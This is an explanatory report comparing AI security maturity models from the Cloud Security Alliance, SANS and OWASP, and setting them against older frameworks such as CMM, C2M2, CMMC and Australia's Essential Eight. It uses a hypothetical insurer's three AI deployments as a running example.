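# Maturity models for securing AI deployments: what each level of model security should require

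## What a maturity level is and three ways to run a model

A maturity model is a scale for rating how consistently and measurably an organisation carries out some kind of work. Each step on the scale is a maturity level. In security, a company can use a maturity model to judge its own programme and decide what to fix next, and a customer or auditor can use it to judge the company from outside. Several bodies published maturity models for AI security in 2025 and 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association known for its cloud security guidance, published one of them, the *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026), which has a separate category for the security of the AI model itself.

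Anyone who sets or assesses maturity levels has to decide what each level should require. For an AI model, that depends a good deal on who holds the model's files and who runs them, because a company can inspect only what it has access to.

### Where the five levels come from

The five-level maturity model began as a way to judge contractors. The Software Engineering Institute opened at Carnegie Mellon University in December 1984 to improve the software that the US Department of Defense depended on. In November 1986, it started work on a maturity framework after it was asked for a way to assess the government's software contractors. Watts Humphrey brought the idea from IBM, where Ron Radice and others working under him had adapted a five-stage grid from Philip Crosby's book *Quality Is Free*. *Characterizing the Software Process* (Humphrey, 1987) set out the five levels and reported early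 trials on some 35 projects in ten organisations. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) is the best-known form of the fuller version, the Capability Maturity Model or CMM.

The idea behind the CMM came from factory quality control. A team that repeats its work in roughly the same way should get roughly the same result, and only then can anyone tell whether a change of method helped. The CMM therefore rates a team's process rather than its product. Paulk and colleagues define maturity as the extent to which a process is "explicitly defined, managed, measured, controlled, and effective".

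Success at the first level, Initial, depends on particular people. The organisation may well have written procedures, so Humphrey's test is to watch what it does in a crisis. If the team drops the procedures and only writes and tests code, the organisation is still at this level. At the Repeatable level, an organisation has enough basic control over plans, costs and changes to repeat an earlier success on similar work. It still relies largely on experience, so a new tool, an unfamiliar kind of product or a new manager can disrupt its work. At the Defined level, the organisation writes down one standard process, trains people in it, and has every project use an approved version adapted to its needs.

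Humphrey thought this third level was powerful but "still only qualitative", because the organisation doesn't yet have much data on how well the process works. At the fourth level, Managed, the organisation collects that data, sets numerical limits and acts when results fall outside them. At the fifth, Optimizing, it uses the data to change the process. Humphrey's example is bug-fixing. A rule of thumb at the time was that finding and fixing a bug took one to four hours by reading the code and 15 to 20 hours by testing. An organisation with such figures for its own work would move effort from testing to reading.

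According to Paulk and colleagues, three things should improve as an organisation moves up the maturity levels. For ten projects of the same size, all due on 1 May, the average delivery date moves closer to 1 May, the ten dates bunch more tightly around it, and eventually the organisation can promise an earlier date.

The levels form an ordinal scale, which ranks them without measuring the distances between them. Level 4 is above level 2, but that doesn't make it twice as good, and the step from 2 to 3 may differ in size from the step from 3 to 4.

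An organisation can borrow practices from higher levels, and Paulk and colleagues expect it to, but they object to skipping a level. A level 1 team may get real value from code review by colleagues, which is a level 3 practice. Under pressure, though, the review gets dropped because no lower-level practice reserves the time for it. They make a similar point about each later step. Measurements mean little across projects that each define the work differently, and an organisation whose results vary widely cannot tell an improvement from noise.

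That argument is persuasive for the lower levels, but levels 4 and 5 had much less evidence behind them. Paulk and colleagues called them "relatively unknown territory" for software, and defined them from a handful of examples and by analogy with other industries. They also had to correct an early misuse of a questionnaire the institute had released in 1987. It was meant as a simple aid for finding weak spots, but too many people took it for the model itself. An assessor of AI security can make the same mistake by treating a spreadsheet of indicators as the model.

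The Cloud Security Alliance adopted the five levels through an earlier ladder for cloud security. It kept the first three names and calls the top two Capable and Efficient. The indicators on both ladders are control objectives, which state outcomes that an assessor can check. The assessor looks for evidence that the organisation meets the objective, in a record such as a log, a configuration export or a test report. IANS's *Intro to the Cloud Security Maturity Model 2.0* (2025), from one of the firms that developed the cloud ladder, cautions that meeting an objective makes it likely, but not certain, that an organisation is near that level.

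The Software Engineering Institute has also built a maturity model for AI, with the consultancy Accenture. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU's Software Engineering Institute and Accenture Release New Framework to Help Organizations* presents it as a way to get predictable value from adopting AI. A company could rate well on a maturity model of that kind and still protect its AI models badly.

### Three things people call a level

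In AI security the word "level" has at least three meanings, and all three scales start at 1.

A maturity level rates a programme, meaning the people, rules and tools an organisation uses to secure all its AI. The Cloud Security Alliance says its model does not determine whether any particular AI project is secure. A company with a mature programme can still run an insecure system, but somebody should be more likely to notice and fix it.

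An assurance level sets how thoroughly somebody must verify a system, based on that system's risk. OWASP, an open community that writes software security standards, uses this meaning in its Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard, a catalogue of 191 testable requirements. Level 1 requirements apply to every AI application, including low-risk internal tools. Level 2 adds requirements for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and level 3 adds more for critical infrastructure and other high-value targets. Needing a high assurance level means that the system could do a lot of damage, not that the organisation is good at security.

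The third meaning is the strength of the attacker that a system can withstand. RAND (2024), a policy research organisation, proposed five security levels for protecting AI models from theft. They range from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber institutions. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares the SL5 attacker to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

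A company that says "We are at level 3" could therefore mean that it has a written standard and applies it everywhere, that one of its systems has passed the deepest checks OWASP defines, or that a stored model is probably safe from crime syndicates and disgruntled employees. These three kinds of level can't be converted into one another, but they can be used together. For example, a company at maturity level 3 might have a standard that requires assurance level 1 for an internal search tool and assurance level 2 for a fraud detector. From here on, "level" without a qualifier means a maturity level.

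### Three ways to run a model

An AI model is stored as a set of files. The most important files hold its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. The weights of the largest models take up terabytes. To use a model, someone loads the weights onto computers with suitable software and opens an endpoint, a network address where the running model accepts requests. An application sends text to the endpoint and gets text back.

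The deployer is the organisation that uses the model. If another company runs the model for the deployer, that company is the provider, whether or not it made the model. The Cloud Security Alliance sorts deployments into three types and tags each control objective with the types it applies to.

In a self-hosted deployment, the deployer holds the model's files and runs them on infrastructure it controls. For example, a hospital might download an open-weight model (one whose maker has published the weights) and run it on its own servers to summarise patient notes. Control is a better test than ownership, which the Alliance's description uses, because a hospital that rents bare servers from a cloud company and loads the weights itself has the same access to the files and the same duty to look after them. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that running a model locally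 means users need not share their data with the model's developer, but outsiders are less able to monitor misuse. The deployer therefore has to monitor for misuse itself.

With platform as a service (PaaS), the deployer uses a model through a cloud company's managed AI service, such as Amazon Bedrock or Azure OpenAI. For example, a retailer might use a model on Bedrock to sort customer emails. The retailer chooses the model and many of its settings, and can usually export logs, but the weights stay with the cloud company.

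In an API/SaaS deployment, the deployer calls the model maker's interface (API) or uses a model built into software it has bought (SaaS, software as a service). A law firm whose word processor includes an AI drafting feature is an API/SaaS deployer, though it may not think of itself as deploying a model. The firm can see the model's inputs and outputs, plus whatever settings and notices the vendor offers. A developer who calls a model maker's API directly usually gets more control, including a choice of model version, but no more access to the weights.

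An organisation's deployment type is separate from its maturity level. Self-hosting gives the most control, but a company that self-hosts carelessly can be less mature than one that buys everything as a service and manages it well. OWASP's 2026 framework covers AI agents, systems that take actions as well as produce text. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* describes it, the framework uses one scale for the type of agent, from an assistant that the vendor fully controls to one that the organisation built itself, and a separate scale for the maturity of governance. The deployment type changes what a level can reasonably require and who can supply the evidence, but changing type does not raise an organisation's level.

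### What each level adds

A published ladder gives a few indicators for each level and cannot cover every practice in every type of deployment. Filling the gaps takes a general rule for what a level adds:

- Level 1, Initial: nothing specific to AI exists.
- Level 2, Repeatable: people carry out the practice by hand for the models they know about, and record what they did.
- Level 3, Defined: a written standard covers every deployment in scope.
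- Level 4, Capable: software enforces the practice automatically, and the organisation measures the results.
- Level 5, Efficient: the practice runs continuously, and the organisation revises it from what attacks and failures show.

Each level keeps the requirements of the levels below it. For example, a company at level 1 has no list of the AI models it uses. At level 2, an analyst compiles a spreadsheet every few months by asking around, and misses any model that nobody mentions. At level 3, a standard requires an entry for every model before it goes into use, and names the approver. At level 4, a network gateway blocks calls to unlisted models, and somebody reports how many calls it blocked and how many models got past it. At level 5, the checks run continuously, and when an unlisted model gets through, the company works out how and changes the gateway or the approval process. The case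 against skipping levels applies here too, because without an agreed standard, a gateway blocks whatever its engineer happened to think of.

This rule is an interpretation of the published ladders. Its level 1 is close to the Cloud Security Alliance's, which has no control objectives because there is nothing to measure. For level 2, the Alliance gives "manual reconciliation across three sources" as a typical indicator. The requirement for records draws more on Cochran (2026), in *SANS AI Security Maturity Model eBook*, a five-stage ladder from the security training institute SANS. Its assessors score each answer from 0 to 5, and a capability reported without supporting documents can score no more than 2. Level 3 follows the CMM's standard process almost directly. OWASP also has a ladder for AI programmes, separate from its verification standard. Tripwire's *Understanding OWASP AI Maturity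 Assessment* describes its three levels, which progress similarly, from ad hoc awareness to continuous optimisation.

The most debatable part of the rule is where it requires automation. Humphrey asked for automatic data collection only as a condition of reaching level 5, and the Cloud Security Alliance's short description of level 5 is a fully automated, self-improving programme. The rule requires automatic enforcement from level 4 because measurement starts to matter there, and Humphrey warned that data gathered by hand is prone to errors and omissions. A failure count based on hand-kept notes is therefore unreliable. Requiring automation only at level 5 would move some requirements up a level without changing their order. The top two levels are also tentative because the Cloud Security Alliance and SANS ladders both date from May 2026, so there has been little time to learn what a level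 5 programme for AI looks like in practice.

### Four practices and an example firm

Once an organisation has chosen a model, it secures it mainly through four practices. Integrity verification checks that the model in use is the one the organisation approved, in case somebody has altered or replaced it. Secure configuration keeps the live settings of the model and its serving software at an approved baseline, to avoid mistakes such as exposing an endpoint to the whole internet. Robustness testing deliberately attacks the model or its application to measure how often it fails, so that the organisation can find weaknesses before an attacker does. Drift monitoring watches for changes in the model's behaviour or inputs after approval, because a system that passed its tests may later behave differently.

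A hypothetical mid-sized insurer with one security team and three AI systems shows how these demands vary with the type of deployment.

The first system is a self-hosted claims model. The insurer downloaded an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, where it reads incoming claims and recommends which to pay quickly and which to pass to a human adjuster. The insurer holds the weights, and nobody else will notice if something happens to them. A wrong recommendation can delay a payment to a customer who needs it or help a fraudulent claim get paid.

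The second is a document summariser, which condenses medical reports and repair estimates for the adjusters. It runs on a cloud company's managed AI service and uses another company's model, so it is a PaaS deployment that depends on two outside firms. The insurer writes the model's instructions and controls which of its staff and systems can use the service. A summary that leaves out an old injury could change the outcome of a claim, and the adjuster might never open the original report.

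The third is a staff assistant, which employees use to draft letters and look up company policy. It sends their requests to a model maker's API, which makes it an API/SaaS deployment. The insurer has no access to the model's files or the computers that run it. It can choose a model version from those the maker offers, limit what staff may send, and keep a record of the answers. The assistant looks the least dangerous of the three systems and has by far the most users.

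## How the AI security maturity models are built

The insurer's security team could rate its programme with any of four AI security maturity models, and would probably get a different rating from each. The Cloud Security Alliance and SANS each published one and OWASP published two, and all four define the scope of AI security differently. People often mention two other documents alongside these models, a verification standard from OWASP and a catalogue of controls from the Alliance, but neither rates a programme.

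### The Cloud Security Alliance's model

The Alliance wrote its AI Security Maturity Model for security leaders who already run an ordinary security programme and have to extend it to AI. It therefore left out general matters such as laptop security. It also left out how well the security team uses AI in its own work. The structure comes from the Alliance's older cloud ladder and has twelve categories in three domains:

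| Domain | Purpose | Categories and their prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | Capabilities that the rest of the programme depends on | Governance (GOV); Organization Management (ORG); identity and access management (IAM); Security Monitoring (MON) |
| Structural | Security of each deployment | Infrastructure Security and Resilience (INF); Model Security (MOD); Application Security (APP); Data Security (DAT) |
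| Procedural | Processes that keep AI secure over time | Risk and Provider Assessment and Management (RSK); AI-Supported Development and Supply Chain Security (DEV); Privacy, Compliance and Audit (CMP); Incident Response (IR) |

An organisation sets a target level and assesses its current level separately for each category. The Cloud Security Alliance expects levels to differ between categories and between departments. A product team that already runs AI agents will probably be ahead of an office that has just switched on an AI assistant. Under this model, a claim of "level 3" is too vague to check unless it names the category, as in "level 3 in Model Security".

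Each category has one to three control objectives at every level from 2 to 5, which makes four to 12 per category and 48 to 144 for the whole model. That is not many for such a broad subject. The Alliance picked objectives that separate one level from the next, so they are more like signs of maturity than goals. Its level 2 example, manual reconciliation across three sources, might mean comparing purchase records, network logs and a staff survey to find out which AI tools people use. The Alliance deliberately leaves stopgaps like that out of its catalogue of recommended controls. A company that has since replaced the manual comparison with automatic discovery has gone past the objective, and an assessor shouldn't mark it down for dropping the manual work.

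Every objective has an identifier. MOD-03.1, for example, is the first control objective at level 3 in Model Security. The workbook is a spreadsheet with a tab for each category, and it lists several other things beside each objective:

- the deployment types it applies to, which can be all three or any combination
- whether an assessor can check it with software, by human review, or either way
- the related controls in the Alliance's catalogue, and related parts of other frameworks.

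The second item is easy to misread. "Automated" there describes how the assessor collects the evidence, not how the company carries out the practice.

The deployment tags let a company that only uses AI through APIs and bought software ignore the objectives meant for self-hosting. Each level has at most three objectives, so filtering might leave very few, and two companies could both claim level 4 in Model Security after meeting quite different objectives. The insurer has all three types of deployment, so it can't filter much out. It would do better to record a result for each deployment before choosing one level for the category.

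A companion document, *AISMM Control Objectives Details*, contains scoring guidance and lists the evidence an assessor should examine, such as logs, configurations and registry entries. It also gives a one-sentence rationale for each objective, explaining why a company that meets it is probably at that level more broadly. The rationale is most useful when a company wants to replace an objective with one that fits its own way of working, which the Alliance allows if the replacement represents the same level. For example, a company might compare two sources when the objective requires three. If the rationale is that the comparison shows staff repeat the check and catch what a single list would miss, the assessor could accept two good sources.

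Some level 4 capabilities assume that other categories have already reached level 3. The Alliance treats these dependencies as guidance, which is looser than the rule against skipping levels in the original CMM. It also advises most organisations not to aim for level 5 in most categories, because the last step is expensive and often reduces risk only slightly. It considers level 3 to 4 a reasonable target for many enterprises in the foundational and structural categories, and smaller organisations may start with level 2 to 3.

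### What Model Security includes

The Alliance's public description of Model Security has seven parts: selection, approval, version pinning, integrity, provenance, parameter bounds and monitoring of the model's behaviour. Selection and approval determine which models the organisation may use. Version pinning keeps an application on one named model version instead of letting it move to a newer one automatically. Provenance is the record of where the model came from. Parameter bounds are presumably limits on settings such as the length or randomness of a model's answers. The category also includes a registry of approved models, which several other categories depend on.

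Seven parts at four levels make 28 combinations, but the category can have at most 12 objectives. Unless some objectives cover several parts, most combinations have no indicator. A company might find an integrity objective at one level and none at the next. The Alliance publishes the category descriptions but requires a sign-in for the workbook with the exact wording, so suppliers and customers who have seen only the public description don't know the precise test.

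Integrity verification and drift monitoring clearly belong to Model Security, but secure configuration is split across four areas. For the insurer's document summariser, Model Security covers the limits on the model's settings, while Application Security covers the model's standing instructions and guardrails (filters on inputs and outputs). Organization Management covers the rules on which cloud AI services anyone in the company may switch on, and IAM covers access for staff and other systems. A manager who looks only at the Model Security rating would miss most of the configuration.

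None of the twelve public descriptions includes robustness testing. The Application Security description includes guardrails, but not attacking them to measure how often they fail. The workbook may well have an objective for this, but until an assessor has checked, a high rating in Model Security is not evidence that anyone has attacked the model.

The model's structure has also had more public review than its control objectives. Mogull (2026) writes in *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* that the categories, domains and level definitions drew more than 600 comments in public review. That feedback led to the deployment tags and to changes in the boundaries of several categories. The control objectives had not been publicly reviewed when the Alliance released the model in May 2026. Mogull, the Alliance's chief analyst, wrote that the Alliance released them early because people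 needed something to work with, and he invited users to report which ones were too strict, too lax or missing. Searches up to early December 2026 found no revised version.

An organisation can therefore plan around the twelve categories with some confidence, but should treat each objective as provisional. A contract that requires "level 3 in Model Security" should name the version of the workbook, because the Alliance expects to keep changing the objectives.

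### The catalogue beneath the ladder

The Alliance's AI Controls Matrix lists the security controls that an AI deployment should have. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, counts 247 of them in 18 domains. Thirteen are in the Model Security domain, which, according to Virtualization Review (2026), covers model integrity, protection of the weights and security while the model is running. The Alliance also calls these entries "control objectives", but "controls" is clearer because none of them indicates a maturity level.

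One control requires independent audits at least once a year. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* tell an auditor to check that independent evaluators cover how the provider develops and runs its models. Unlike the steps of a maturity ladder, this control has no basic version for a level 2 company or advanced version for a level 5 one, so any provider that doesn't get the audits done has a gap.

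A mapping column in the maturity workbook links the workbook's objectives to controls in the catalogue. A company aiming for level 4 in Model Security can use it to find the controls it should have in place. Some objectives map to several controls, and others, like the manual reconciliation, map to none. Companies apply the controls to each deployment and use the maturity levels to rate the programme that manages all of them.

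The control identifiers can cause mistakes because the two documents number them differently. The "03" in the maturity workbook's MOD-03.1 means level 3, while the catalogue's MDS-13 is the thirteenth control in the Model Security domain. MDS-13 concerns secure serialization, which means saving a model in a file format that can't run hidden code when somebody loads it. The workbook's mappings may also point to an older version of the catalogue, since the maturity model came out on 19 May 2026 and Virtualization Review was describing version 1.1 of the catalogue by 26 June.

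The catalogue comes with a questionnaire of 320 questions, the AI-CAIQ, which a company can use on itself or send to a supplier. The Alliance provides separate guidance for five roles, including model providers, cloud providers and AI customers. As an AI customer, for example, the insurer could ask the firm behind its staff assistant for a completed questionnaire.

A provider can also submit its answers to the Alliance's public STAR registry. Bregkou describes two stages, a self-assessment (STAR for AI Level 1) and certification by an outside auditor (STAR for AI Level 2). These levels indicate who checked the provider's controls and are unrelated to the maturity levels.

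### The SANS model

SANS released its AI Security Maturity Model a week before the Alliance's. Its three pillars are Protect, which covers the security of the organisation's AI systems; Utilize, which covers the security team's own use of AI; and Govern, which covers policy, risk and oversight. The five stages run from Unaware / Ad Hoc to Optimizing / Adaptive. For each stage, SANS Institute (2026) gives indicators for the programme and its people, metrics, and ordered steps for reaching the next stage. This gives a team more guidance than the Alliance's short list of indicators.

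The organisation also offers the model as a ten-minute online questionnaire, *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026). It has five questions for each pillar and a short description of what earns each score. For example, a company scores 2 on its inventory of AI systems if the list covers only approved tools and has known gaps. It scores 3 if the list is comprehensive and names an owner and an approved use for every system. A score of 5 requires software that continuously finds AI systems and updates the list.

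The Utilize pillar is a distraction for anyone interested in model security. Its five questions cover topics such as the security team's use of AI to sort alerts and hunt for intruders, which the Alliance deliberately excluded. The insurer could raise its Utilize score by buying a better alerting tool without making its claims model any safer. SANS limits the pillar's effect on the overall stage by giving it less weight in most industry profiles and by capping the stage when one pillar is weak. The Protect score is still a better guide to model security than the overall stage.

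Protect directly covers two of the four practices, with one question on verifying the origin and integrity of models and another on adversarial testing. A question on secure development and guardrails partly covers configuration. None of the 15 questions covers monitoring a model for changes in behaviour. The inventory question requires a company to track "drift" as a metric to score a 4, but there the word means that the list of AI systems has fallen out of date. An assessor who searches the questionnaire for "drift" could easily mistake this for model monitoring and give credit for it.

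The questionnaire's other weakness for this purpose is that it has a setting for industry but none for type of deployment. SANS asks whether the company can verify the origin and integrity of every model and AI service before using it. The insurer can do that for the self-hosted claims model but has to rely on the model maker for the staff assistant, a difference that a single score for both systems doesn't show.

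### OWASP's two maturity models

The OWASP AI Maturity Assessment (AIMA) has the widest scope of the four maturity models, covering fairness and transparency as well as security. OWASP adapted it from its Software Assurance Maturity Model, which it uses to rate how organisations build secure software. Tripwire lists AIMA's eight domains as Responsible AI, Governance, Data Management, Privacy, Design, Implementation, Verification and Operations.

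Each AIMA domain has three levels and two streams. Cyber Compliance Watch lists the streams as "Create & Promote", which covers putting a practice in place, and "Measure & Improve", which covers monitoring and refining it. The second stream makes measurement part of the assessment from the start, whereas in the CMM it becomes central only at level 4. If the insurer wrote good rules for its claims model but never looked at the results, it would score higher on the first stream than on the second.

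Meucci (2025), in *AI Inside*, gives four possible scores for the self-assessment: 0 for no maturity, 0.33 for initial, 0.66 for partial and 1 for full. Meucci, who leads the project and also runs an AI company, suggests that customers use AIMA to judge their suppliers. He ranks the proof a supplier might offer, from weakest to strongest: a promise to follow its own guidelines, its own internal assessment report, and a certificate from an AIMA assessment. A common yardstick makes suppliers easier to compare, but an AIMA result rates a supplier's practices as a whole. A customer who needs to know whether a particular model resists attack would have to ask for test results.

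AIMA has no separate domain for the model. Model security falls mainly under Implementation (including secure deployment), Verification (including testing) and Operations (including monitoring). A company with careful privacy rules and a strong ethics policy could get a good average score despite weak results in those three domains, so anyone using AIMA for model security should read the domain scores separately.

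OWASP's second model, the Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model, appeared in June 2026 in *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*. It is a grid of agent types against levels of governance maturity. The first tier of agent is shadow AI, the tools that staff adopt without approval. Each cell is green if governance matches the agent, yellow if the security team may not see everything the agent does, and red if the organisation is running an agent it can't properly govern.

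Sources differ on the grid's size. Infosecurity Magazine lists six tiers of agent and four levels of governance, while *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)*, published by the software security vendor Cycode, counts nine tiers and five levels. The larger count is more likely to be right, because the magazine's list stops at an agent that the organisation built itself, yet the same article says the scale continues to multi-agent and federated systems.

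The insurer's claims model shows how the grid works. If the insurer let it pay small claims by itself rather than only make recommendations, it would become a custom in-house agent, the most advanced tier on the magazine's list. The insurer would be at governance level 1 if it had only a general AI policy, occasionally tested its systems by attacking them, and set no limits on what an agent may decide. OWASP offers two ways to fix this mismatch between the agent and its governance. The insurer can build controls designed for agents, such as live monitoring and a reliable way to stop payments, or it can remove the payment permission until its existing controls are enough.

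The second option makes the grid unusually practical, because on the other ladders the only way to close a gap is to improve the programme. The grid is a tool for deciding how much freedom an agent should have, and it offers little on models. Its governance levels do include records of versions and components at level 2 and live dashboards for drift at level 3. These levels start at 0, and level 3 includes automatic policy enforcement, which puts it closer to level 4 than to level 3 on the Alliance's ladder.

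### OWASP's verification standard

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is for checking one system at a time. Version 1.0 has twelve chapters and uses assurance levels. OWASP recommends at least level 2 for most systems in production.

Each requirement begins with "Verify" and describes something a tester can check. For example, C9.4.3 reads "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." A tester can check this by looking up the schedule and the dates of the last changes. A separate wiki gives the threat behind each requirement, the steps and tools for checking it, and known problems with the check. OWASP recommends including the version in any reference, as in v1.0-C9.4.3, because the numbers may change, and it was already preparing the next minor release when it published that advice.

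OWASP's chapters cover all four practices. Integrity verification falls mainly under chapter 3, on the model's lifecycle, and chapter 6, on its supply chain. The core goal of chapter 3, *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, according to an April 2026 text, is to ensure that only authorised and validated models reach production. Chapter 4 covers configuration, chapter 11 robustness against attack, and chapter 12 monitoring. OWASP left governance and risk assessment methods to other frameworks. A maturity model covers how to decide which systems need which assurance level and how to make sure that the checks are repeated after the first audit.

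### Choosing between them

The table compares the six documents by their public descriptions. The full versions may cover more.

| Framework | What it rates | Main users | Integrity verification | Secure configuration | Robustness testing | Drift monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance maturity model | A security programme, by category | Security leaders | In Model Security | Spread over several categories | Not in any category description | In Model Security and Security Monitoring |
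| SANS Institute maturity model | A security programme, including its own use of AI | Security leaders who need a first assessment | One question | Partly, in a question on secure development | One question | Only changes in the inventory |
| OWASP AI Maturity Assessment | Practices for secure and responsible AI | Engineers, managers, lawyers and auditors | Partly, in Implementation | Partly, in Implementation | In Verification | In Operations |
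| OWASP agent grid | The match between an agent and its governance | Teams that approve agents | Records of versions and components | Limits on permissions | Occasional attacks, at level 1 | Live dashboards, at level 3 |
| OWASP verification standard | One system | Engineers, testers, auditors and buyers | Chapters 3 and 6 | Chapter 4 | Chapter 11 | Chapter 12 |
| AI Controls Matrix | Whether controls are in place | Providers, customers and auditors | In Model Security | In Infrastructure Security and other domains | Not in the summary | Not in the summary |

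The Alliance's model is the best starting point for setting levels of model security across an organisation. It is the only one of the four maturity models with a category for the AI model itself, and its deployment tags address a problem that the SANS questionnaire does not cover. Its weakness is that its objectives are few and were released without public review. OWASP's verification standard can supply the missing detail, especially on robustness testing. A company could define each practice by the standard's requirements, then use the Alliance's levels to describe how consistently it carries out that practice.

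A team that has never assessed its AI security and has an afternoon to spare should start with the SANS questionnaire and read the Protect score first. AIMA is a better fit for a company whose board wants a single assessment of security, privacy and fairness, provided nobody relies on the average. For a customer checking a supplier, the AI-CAIQ gives broad coverage, but individual requirements from the verification standard are easier to write into a contract.

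The insurer doesn't need all six. It could rate its programme on the Alliance's ladder once a year, test the claims model and the document summariser against the verification standard at assurance level 2, and send the AI-CAIQ to the companies behind the summariser and the staff assistant. It would need OWASP's grid only if somebody proposed letting the claims model pay customers without an adjuster's approval.

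## How they compare with other security maturity frameworks

Security teams were using maturity models long before any existed for AI. The older frameworks come from cloud security, defence contracting, the energy industry, government IT and software development, and many companies already have a rating on at least one of them. They differ in what they rate, how an organisation moves up a level, whether each level includes the levels below it, who does the assessment, and what consequences the rating has.

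### Ladders that rate how an organisation works

The framework most similar to the Alliance's AI maturity model is the Cloud Security Maturity Model 2.0, which the consultancy Securosis and the research firm IANS developed with the Alliance and released in February 2024. According to Rich (2024), in *Check out the shiny new Cloud Security Maturity Model 2.0!*, it has nearly 100 control objectives, each matched where possible with a technical control that software can assess. IANS gives the example of requiring every user to log in with a second factor. A company could enforce this at the login portal, block requests made without it, and monitor for exceptions, and each method has its own technical check.

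The AI ladder combines the cloud ladder's network, workload and resilience categories into one, which makes room for Model Security and AI-supported development. Unlike the cloud ladder, it has no column of technical checks, so a company that wants to test an objective on Amazon Bedrock has general guidance on evidence but must work out the exact settings itself. When the cloud ladder came out, its own checks were complete only for Amazon's cloud.

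The US Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model (C2M2)* dates from 2012, and version 2.1, from June 2022, is still current. It groups more than 350 practices into ten domains, such as risk management and workforce management, and assigns each practice a level from 1 to 3. Each domain also has an objective for management activities, such as documenting the work and giving it enough people. Industrial Cyber's *DOE rolls out version 2.1 of its C2M2 model* explains that the levels apply to each domain separately and are cumulative within it, so a domain missing a level 1 practice cannot reach even level 1, however advanced its other practices are.

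Organisations rate themselves on the Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model (C2M2), and the result doesn't oblige them to do anything. The Department of Energy offers US energy companies free help with the evaluation and never collects the data. This removes one motive for exaggerating, but it also gives customers no independent reason to trust the rating.

OWASP's Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM) covers 15 software development practices at three levels, and teams get credit for higher-level work even if they skip a lower level. The assessor scores each activity from 0 to 1, based mainly on how much of the company's software it covers, and adds up the scores for the three levels. A team that fully carries out the level 1 activity, skips level 2 and does half of level 3 would score 1.5. Under C2M2's cumulative rule, a team with the same gap would stay at level 1.

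The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), run by the software security company Black Duck, describes what companies do, not what they should do. Its assessors interview a company's staff and record which of more than 100 activities the company does. Common activities are at level 1 and rare ones are at level 3. This lets a company see how it compares with others, but a rare activity isn't necessarily a better one. A company can also do something at level 3 without doing everything at levels 1 and 2.

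CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has a maturity model for zero trust, the principle that a system should check every request, even those from inside the organisation's network. Version 2.0, from April 2023, has four stages: Traditional, Initial, Advanced and Optimal. An agency moves up mainly by automating manual settings and connecting its controls for identity, devices, networks, applications and data. CISA expects some automation from the second stage, while the working rule for AI models requires automatic enforcement only at level 4. The later start seems reasonable because tools for managing logins and devices are much more established than tools for checking models, but it may look too lenient in a few years.

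Many companies build their ordinary security programme on the Cybersecurity Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Version 2.0, released in February 2024, includes four tiers that describe how rigorously an organisation governs and manages cyber risk: Partial, Risk Informed, Repeatable and Adaptive. NIST doesn't certify anyone against the tiers, and it stated in the framework's first version that they were not maturity levels, but companies often use them that way.

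Levels with the same name don't always match across frameworks. "Repeatable" is the second level on the AI ladder but the third tier in NIST's framework, and "Initial" is the lowest level on the AI ladder but the second stage in CISA's model.

### Ladders made of fixed requirements

The US defence department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is a maturity model mostly in name. The first version, from 2020, had five levels and rated how well contractors had established their security processes. In 2021 the department dropped the process ratings and cut the levels to three.

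The CMMC level a contractor needs now depends on the type and sensitivity of the information it handles, according to the Department of War. Level 1 has 15 basic requirements and covers ordinary contract information that isn't meant for the public. Level 2 has 110 requirements and covers more sensitive unclassified information. Level 3 adds another 24, according to Morgan Lewis (2026). SecurityWeek says Level 3 is meant to protect against advanced persistent threats, which are skilled attackers who keep working at one target, often for a government. CMMC levels therefore resemble assurance levels more than maturity levels. A contractor moves up because it wants more sensitive work, which brings more requirements, not because it has become better at meeting the old ones.

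CMMC also has much heavier consequences than the process ladders, since a contractor without the required level can't win the contract. The department had planned to require certification by outside assessors for many level 2 contracts from 10 November 2026. It suspended that phase on 13 July 2026 and began a review. For now, CMMC requires only self-assessments, at levels 1 and 2, and the department carries out some assessments of its own. A level 2 self-assessment lasts three years if the contractor affirms every year that it still complies. The contractor may leave certain gaps open for up to 180 days.

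Cost was one of the main reasons for the suspension. The US Small Business Administration estimates that third-party certification could cost a small firm up to about $593,800 (cited in Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). It is less clear how much of the burden comes from the assessment itself. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* describes internal summaries of 997 responses to the department's request for comments. Companies often complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty over which information they had to protect. Some also complained about assessors' fees, but many of the other costs come from security requirements that contractors have had to meet for years.

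Those costs remain with or without a certificate. Self-assessment has its own problem, because contractors can overestimate their compliance. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on two vendor surveys that found contractors more confident than their proof justified. In late October the task force running the review outlined several options, including restarting outside certification on a narrower scale, but the department had not approved any of them. A company that wants to require "level 4, independently assessed" from its AI suppliers would face the same questions about cost and who is qualified to assess.

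Australia's Essential Eight is also a set of specific requirements, but it bases them on the kinds of attackers they should stop. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber intelligence agency, publishes eight measures for ordinary office IT, including patching, backups and multi-factor login, each with levels from zero to three. Level one should stop attackers who use widely available tools on whichever victim is easiest, level two those who invest more time in a chosen target, and level three those who adapt and rely less on public tools.

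VMIA, the insurer for the state government of Victoria, advises organisations to reach the same level on all eight measures before moving up to the next. Excellent backups don't make up for a login page with no second factor, because an attacker will target the login page.

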